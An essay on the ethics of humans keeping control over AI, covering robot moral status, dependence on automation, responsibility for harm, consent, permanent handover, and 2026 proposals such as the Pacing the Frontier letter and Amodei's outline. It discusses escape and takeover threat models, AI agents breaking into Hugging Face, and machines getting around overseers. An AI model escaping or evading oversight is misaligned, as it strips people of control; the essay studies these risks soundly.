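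This gives the people who build robots a duty to back up each robot's memory elsewhere and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human before a robot from a burning building. They have no reason to make a robot suffer when someone damages it, since it can report the damage without minding. A later blog post, *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015), adds that people will own whatever they manufacture, and so shouldn't manufacture beings that are owed moral concern.

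People don't always treat machines as replaceable. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, discusses American soldiers in Iraq who thought of their bomb-disposal robots as teammates, and cases in which a soldier risked his life to save one. Bryson could use these soldiers as evidence for her view, because if the robots felt nothing, the men were risking their lives for equipment.

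But builders can follow Bryson's advice only if they know what would make a machine matter morally, and nobody has settled that. Daniel Dennett suggested giving machines the benefit of the doubt. Bryson answers that this has drawbacks too, because people have limited time, money and affection, and whatever they give to a machine they can't give to each other. That is true, but it would be a poor excuse for neglecting machines if they turned out to suffer.

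Some philosophers would let machines serve us even if builders gave them minds like people's. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends designing intelligent robots that want to serve. Petersen acknowledges the objection that this would seem to permit engineering human beings who were eager to be servants.

Pettit's theory gives a clear reason to reject both becoming a superintelligence's contented pets and keeping contented robot servants, if those robots are persons. A servant who loves serving is still at the master's mercy, so people who object to being pets can't consistently approve of keeping such servants. They can approve of Bryson's robots, which aren't persons. But a very capable tool would still give its owner power over everybody else, so building machines without wills of their own wouldn't be enough to keep people free.

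### Masters who depend on their servants

Even if machines are only tools, people may lose something by having them do all the work. G. W. F. Hegel described a similar loss in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people each want the other to recognise them as free, so they fight. One gives in to save his life and becomes the other's servant. But recognition from someone he doesn't respect means little to the master. He also stops dealing with the world directly, because the servant does the work. Through that work, the servant learns how things behave and comes to understand himself through what he makes.

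Juchniewicz notes that several philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh, have applied this story to machines. In this version the danger is that people *remain* masters. They rely on machines they couldn't replace, lose touch with the things the machines handle, and forget how to do the work. Repairing a machine helps restore this knowledge more than supervising it does, because watching a screen isn't the same as working with pipes and water.

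Hegel's story doesn't fit automation perfectly, because his servant gains some of the independence that the master loses, while a pumping system gains nothing when a city's engineers forget their trade. Talk of masters and machines can also distract from what happens between people, for example when automation makes some rich and others unemployed.

Still, the story shows a loss that Pettit's theory misses. A pump has no will and can't dominate anyone, so people who depend on it completely may be free in his sense but quite helpless. Their position becomes worse if only the company that made the pump can repair it, because the company can then threaten to stop repairs and so dominates them.

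### Insurance and value in itself

People can value control over a machine because it lets them limit the damage when the machine goes wrong, but they can also value control for its own sake. The difference matters most if machines become very reliable. As accidents become rarer, control is less useful for limiting damage, and it can even make things less safe, as in an example Nyholm cites of a self-driving car that obeys a passenger's order to stop in the middle of a motorway. The value of control for its own sake doesn't depend on how often the machine makes mistakes.

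In the invented example from the discussion of handover, rule by a good machine was worth 100, rule by a bad one 0, and permanent human rule 40. Suppose we subtract a fixed amount from the value of rule by either machine, for the freedom people lose however well it rules. The table shows how sure people would then have to be that the machine was good before its permanent rule became better than their own.

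| Cost of lost freedom | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 40% |
| 20 | More than 60% |
| 50 | More than 90% |
| 60 or more | No confidence is enough |

Someone who holds the view in the first row values control only for its results, as Bentham's Bulldog is inclined to value voting. Evidence that a machine was safe could persuade that person to accept its rule, but not someone who holds the view in the last row and objects to having a master at all. Sparrow needs the view in the last row to reject even a perfectly reliable ruler, but his argument establishes only that having a master is bad to some degree.

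It is hard to say how much the loss of control should matter. Two cities could have identical water policies, one chosen by the residents' vote and the other by a machine that always chooses exactly what the residents would have chosen. Someone who prefers the first city, and really believes that the machine will never make a mistake, values control for its own sake. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum would have a reason to prefer the first city, because she considers political participation in itself part of a good life.

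But a voter in a city of a million people has very little control over the water. If the machine took over, she would lose that little control, along with her standing as someone whose objections the city has to answer. Most people have much more control over their own work, friendships and beliefs, and Nyholm's examples of self-control are more convincing there. A kind machine might not interfere with any of these. Sparrow would reply that people would then have their private lives only because the machine allowed it.

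Many conclusions about machines don't depend on the answer to this question. Control's value as insurance is enough to justify testing a machine before trusting it, keeping operators in practice, and refusing to make a transfer of power permanent while anyone has serious doubts. It also gives people a reason to control machines that might be persons, since a being with rights can still be dangerous. But it can't justify refusing a ruler that had proved completely reliable. That would require control to be valuable in itself, and valuable enough to outweigh the lives such a ruler would save.

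People who take that position have to apply it to machines as well. If it is bad for anyone to live at another's mercy, it is bad for a machine that has a life of its own, so keeping one under permanent human control would also be a wrong. This gives them an especially strong reason to hope that builders follow Bryson's advice and never create such a machine.

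## Who is responsible, and what each view asks people to do

When a city loses control of its water supply to a machine, who should answer for it depends a lot on how people describe what happened. If the machine escaped, the obvious people to blame are the company that trained it and whoever was supposed to contain it. If people gave up control passively, many more could be blamed. The mayor didn't replace the retired operators, the council was saving money, voters liked the lower bills, and the company sold a product that worked. Each did something small and fairly reasonable, so possibly nobody will answer for the result.

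A company can also use either description as an excuse, by talking about an escape as if it were a storm or by pointing out that everybody chose to use its product. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison with a storm. He argues that AI doesn't carry a fixed probability of disaster. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good choices can make the risks very small. But if Mowshowitz is right, developers would still be responsible for building something they couldn't make safe.

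### Harm that nobody could predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. But someone who trains a neural network doesn't write out its steps and can't, even in principle, predict how it will behave later. Matthias concludes that it would be wrong to hold that person morally or legally responsible, so society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. Blaming the machine doesn't help, because punishment can't deter a machine that can't suffer.

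The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. A tiger's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but knows that tigers bite. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no AI company could say that it had never imagined such a break-in. The first harm of a new kind may be nobody's fault, but somebody is usually at fault once that kind of harm has happened several times.

Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself. Under this rule, if a pumping system burst a water main and did $10 million of damage that no reasonable test could have prevented, the company would owe nothing and the residents would bear the loss. *Strict* liability would make the company pay the $10 million even though it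 was not at fault. That would compensate the residents, though it might also keep some useful machines off the market.

Matthias's argument does not apply to the ten firms that each gain by delegating to machines, because those machines do exactly what their owners want and anyone can predict the result. Liability for carelessness does not apply either, because no firm was careless.

### The nearest person

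Matthias worries that nobody will get the blame, while the anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, describes Elish's *moral* crumple zone as the reverse, in which a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

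Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height suddenly had to. In both cases the operators did make mistakes, but in situations that other people had designed.

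An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, puts the safety driver of Uber's test car in Tempe in the same position. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had built a car that couldn't make an emergency stop on its own, and had given her the kind of long, uneventful monitoring task that Bainbridge warned about.

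Similarly, if the ten firms' machines all failed in the same week, investigators might find that the last remaining technician at one of them had pressed the wrong switch. News coverage would probably focus on her rather than on the ten boards of directors that had each stopped training technicians years earlier.

If a law keeps a human in the loop by requiring a person to approve every decision, there will always be someone to blame, even if she doesn't deserve it. Whether she does depends on what she could have done with the time, information and authority she had.

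### When everyone helped to cause it

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that some injustices have no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy finds another place she can just afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have. She and her children may become homeless, although the developer, the landlord and the letting agent have all behaved normally and within the law.

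Young contrasts the *liability model*, which assigns responsibility for past harm to the person whose wrongful act caused it, with her *social connection model*. Under the second model, everyone whose ordinary actions help keep an unjust system going shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they did nothing blameworthy. How much each person should do depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

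The ten-firm example shows when this is useful. In the original version, each firm that delegates harms the other nine by a total of 9, so a court could in principle hold it liable for that amount. But the harm might not begin until six firms have delegated, when the local technical college closes because too few people want to train. If all ten delegate, each firm can truthfully say that the college would have closed anyway. The liability model is hard to apply here because no single firm made the difference, but under Young's model all ten are responsible for fixing the problem.

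She would expect the firms to press for a fine on delegating, and the largest and most profitable ones to do the most. She wouldn't necessarily require one firm to refuse to delegate on its own, since that might only bankrupt it. The firms' workers would share the task of pressing for the fine because they have the most to gain, and a union could organise them.

In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that this is too forgiving. She argues that people who have a responsibility to change something and ignore it for years should eventually be blamed. This seems right, because otherwise people could cede control passively and never have to answer for it. Firms that drifted into delegating may deserve little blame at first, but they deserve a good deal if they then spent five years lobbying against the fine.

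### Whether going along counts as consent

Perhaps nobody has to answer for passive ceding, because people agreed to it by freely using the software. John Locke made a similar argument about governments in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Hardly anyone has explicitly promised to obey their government, so Locke relied on *tacit consent*, which he thought people give by enjoying what a government protects, whether they own land in the country, lodge there for a week or just travel freely on the highway. By the same reasoning, people who enjoy cheap water and instant answers have agreed to let machines supply both.

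David Hume answered Locke in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages can't freely choose to leave his country, so his staying doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man hasn't consented to the captain's authority by remaining on board, because he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

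Many people who depend on machines are somewhere between Locke's traveller, who is free to leave the country, and Hume's sleeper, who was carried aboard a ship and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who lets an app plan her meals can stop tomorrow. A clerk whose employer requires him to use an AI assistant can refuse only by losing his job, and a patient whose only nearby hospital relies on AI has even less choice. As more of the economy comes to depend on machines, more people become unable to refuse them without serious loss.

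Silence can be real consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for the next board meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed. This works because the board members know what he is asking, have time to object and would lose little by doing so. In passive ceding, nobody asks people whether they want to give up control. A resident may agree to automatic billing, then to automatic pumps, then to a smaller staff, without being asked whether the city should give up the ability to run its own water supply. She also can't consent on behalf of her neighbours, who may have used none of these things and will still lose their influence.

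People can therefore be responsible for something they didn't consent to. A man who spends slightly too much every month hasn't agreed to go bankrupt, but he is partly responsible when he does. People who passively cede control to machines may be responsible in the same way. Even if Locke's argument worked, tacit consent would justify a machine's rule only if people could take control back, because he thought they could remove a legislature that betrayed their trust.

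### Whether a vote could make it permanent

A deliberate handover could at least start with a clear question and a vote, but John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to think that wouldn't be enough. Mill would let adults do almost anything that harmed only themselves, but he would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery. He argued that we leave a man's choices alone for the sake of his freedom, which this choice would end, so the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free". Mill also thought a person's choices are evidence of what is good for that person, and someone who can never choose again can't provide any more of that evidence.

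A permanent handover of control differs from other irreversible choices, such as having an operation or flooding a valley to build a dam, because it takes away the power to make later decisions. Mill's argument does not depend on the master being cruel, so it also applies to a benevolent machine.

This argument may not persuade people who value voting only because it leads to good results. They can say that people should accept a machine that would rule better. But then the good results justify the handover, with or without a vote. Castro quotes Amodei's statement that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination", and these are two separate requirements. A fair vote might make a handover legitimate, but a permanent handover would still end self-determination.

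Mill's slave also sells only himself, but if 60% of a country vote to be ruled by a machine forever, they give away the freedom of the other 40% and of everyone born later. Locke held that a father can't bind his children by any agreement. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, suggesting that every law should expire after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements, and that people who inherit them can fairly inherit the debts too.

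A supporter of handover could use Madison's argument that people born later would benefit, since they would inherit a world without cancer. That might justify leaving them a debt, but it doesn't justify leaving them without the power to change anything. A vote could more easily justify a 20-year handover that would end unless people renewed it. That meets Mill's objection and gives each generation a say, provided the machine gave back control and somebody still knew how to do its job.

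### Remedies that help more than one view

Each view has its own favourite remedy, but most of the remedies also do something for people who hold the other views.

| Remedy | Against escape | Against passive ceding | For handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain machines and slow development | The main remedy | Gives institutions time to adapt | Gives people time to test the machine |
| Keep institutions dependent on people | Little direct help | The main remedy | Helps people decide, and later reverse it |
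| Set tested conditions for handover | May reveal a bad goal | Makes people decide openly | The main remedy |
| Give overseers time and real authority | Helps until a machine can get around them | Helps if they use it | Useful during a trial period |
| Maintain human skills | Lets people manage while a machine is off | Keeps recovery possible | Lets people take control back |

Maintaining human skills helps under every view, and partnership depends on it. Paying for this is unusually safe, because operators who can run the pumps by hand are useful even if every theory about AI is wrong. These skills wouldn't stop a superintelligence, though, and no single city or firm has much reason to pay for them while its competitors don't.

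Slower development also helps nearly everyone, except people who expect good machines to save many lives soon and who therefore think every month of delay means more deaths.

Other remedies conflict with each other. Containing dangerous machines is easier if only a few well-guarded companies build them and a powerful agency watches those companies. But people who fear passive ceding want power to stay spread out, and they worry about governments that no longer need their citizens. Court review of the agency's decisions and published reasons for them could reduce this conflict. Parekh (2026) writes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, an investor's newsletter, that Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking models so that officials can't make arbitrary, secret decisions.

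A harder conflict is over whether machines should always let people correct them or switch them off. Such machines would suit people who fear that AI will escape human control, but they would also obey the dictators whom Simon Friederich wants machines to resist. Human oversight also conflicts with automatic defences against very fast attacks.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 are examples of these remedies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement from July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warn that automated AI research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of improvement.

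The AI lab employees who signed the open letter don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength, because people who disagree about when to slow down could all sign. He cites a count that puts the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter. Nate Soares found it too mild, and argued that security measures and oversight would be useless once machines were rapidly improving themselves.

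The letter is mainly about escape, but it uses the same reasoning as the ten firms. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers are roughly like employees asking someone to create the fine, which is the sort of joint action Young had in mind. The letter doesn't say who would decide to use the tools. It also doesn't deal with ordinary dependence on machines that work well, since AI could advance at a moderate pace and still replace every operator in the city.

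The employees asked the government to act, but not everyone agreed that it should go first. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter, hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), that called on the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately. John Schulman, who signed the July letter, also wanted companies to start before the government got involved. Later in September, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. When responsibility is shared, it is easy for each party to argue that another should begin.

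### Amodei's outline for a law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI improves AI, and a way to pace the most advanced models. Parekh explains that the government could block a model's training as well as its release, and that the evaluators inside companies would work like bank examiners.

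The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly better model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's earlier instalment, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic has started with 14 days, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work.

Requiring each model to wait before helping to build the next one matters more as machines get faster. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year under that rule.

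| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, however fast its machines worked. But older models could continue the research during the wait, and a single generation might be a very large step. The wait gives people time to examine each model, which helps only if they can understand what they find.

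Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is a real disadvantage in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It was voluntary, and Amodei still thinks stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable.

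His outline addresses escape and misuse by people. None of its five principles would stop an office or a ministry from coming to depend on a machine that passed every test. Anthropic did propose wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These would protect people's incomes, and capital accounts could give them a share in the machines. But people who fear passive ceding would reply that income doesn't replace the power to strike. The outline also doesn't specify who may transfer public authority to a machine, though Amodei has said elsewhere that he opposes such transfers.

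On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This goes further than Amodei's outline in one way, because people can still check a machine's work if they aren't too far behind it. But Parekh notes that the essay gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement. In a commentary with the same title, the Canadian education researcher Downes (2026) thinks the essay amounts to saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI would also require proof of safeguards before going past each threshold, but without an enforcer the company would judge its own proof.

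### Burnham's call to keep humans in control

In a speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), British prime minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and incidents. Third, independent experts should check them. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is doing good and is out of the hands of bad actors.

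Burnham's principle is the only one of the three proposals that clearly rules out a permanent handover, because it includes the word "always". He adds that elected governments should shape AI's future, which would also rule out leaving it to a few owners. The compact's protection against escape depends on methods that don't exist yet. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. A country that took the first guardrail literally would have to hold back its most advanced models until someone found a way to ensure this.

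The compact is weakest on the passive ceding of control. A government could keep the legal right to step in for decades, lose everyone who knew what to do after stepping in, and still formally meet the guardrail. Negotiators could fix this at fairly low expense by having each country run some essential services without AI for a few days every year and publish what failed.
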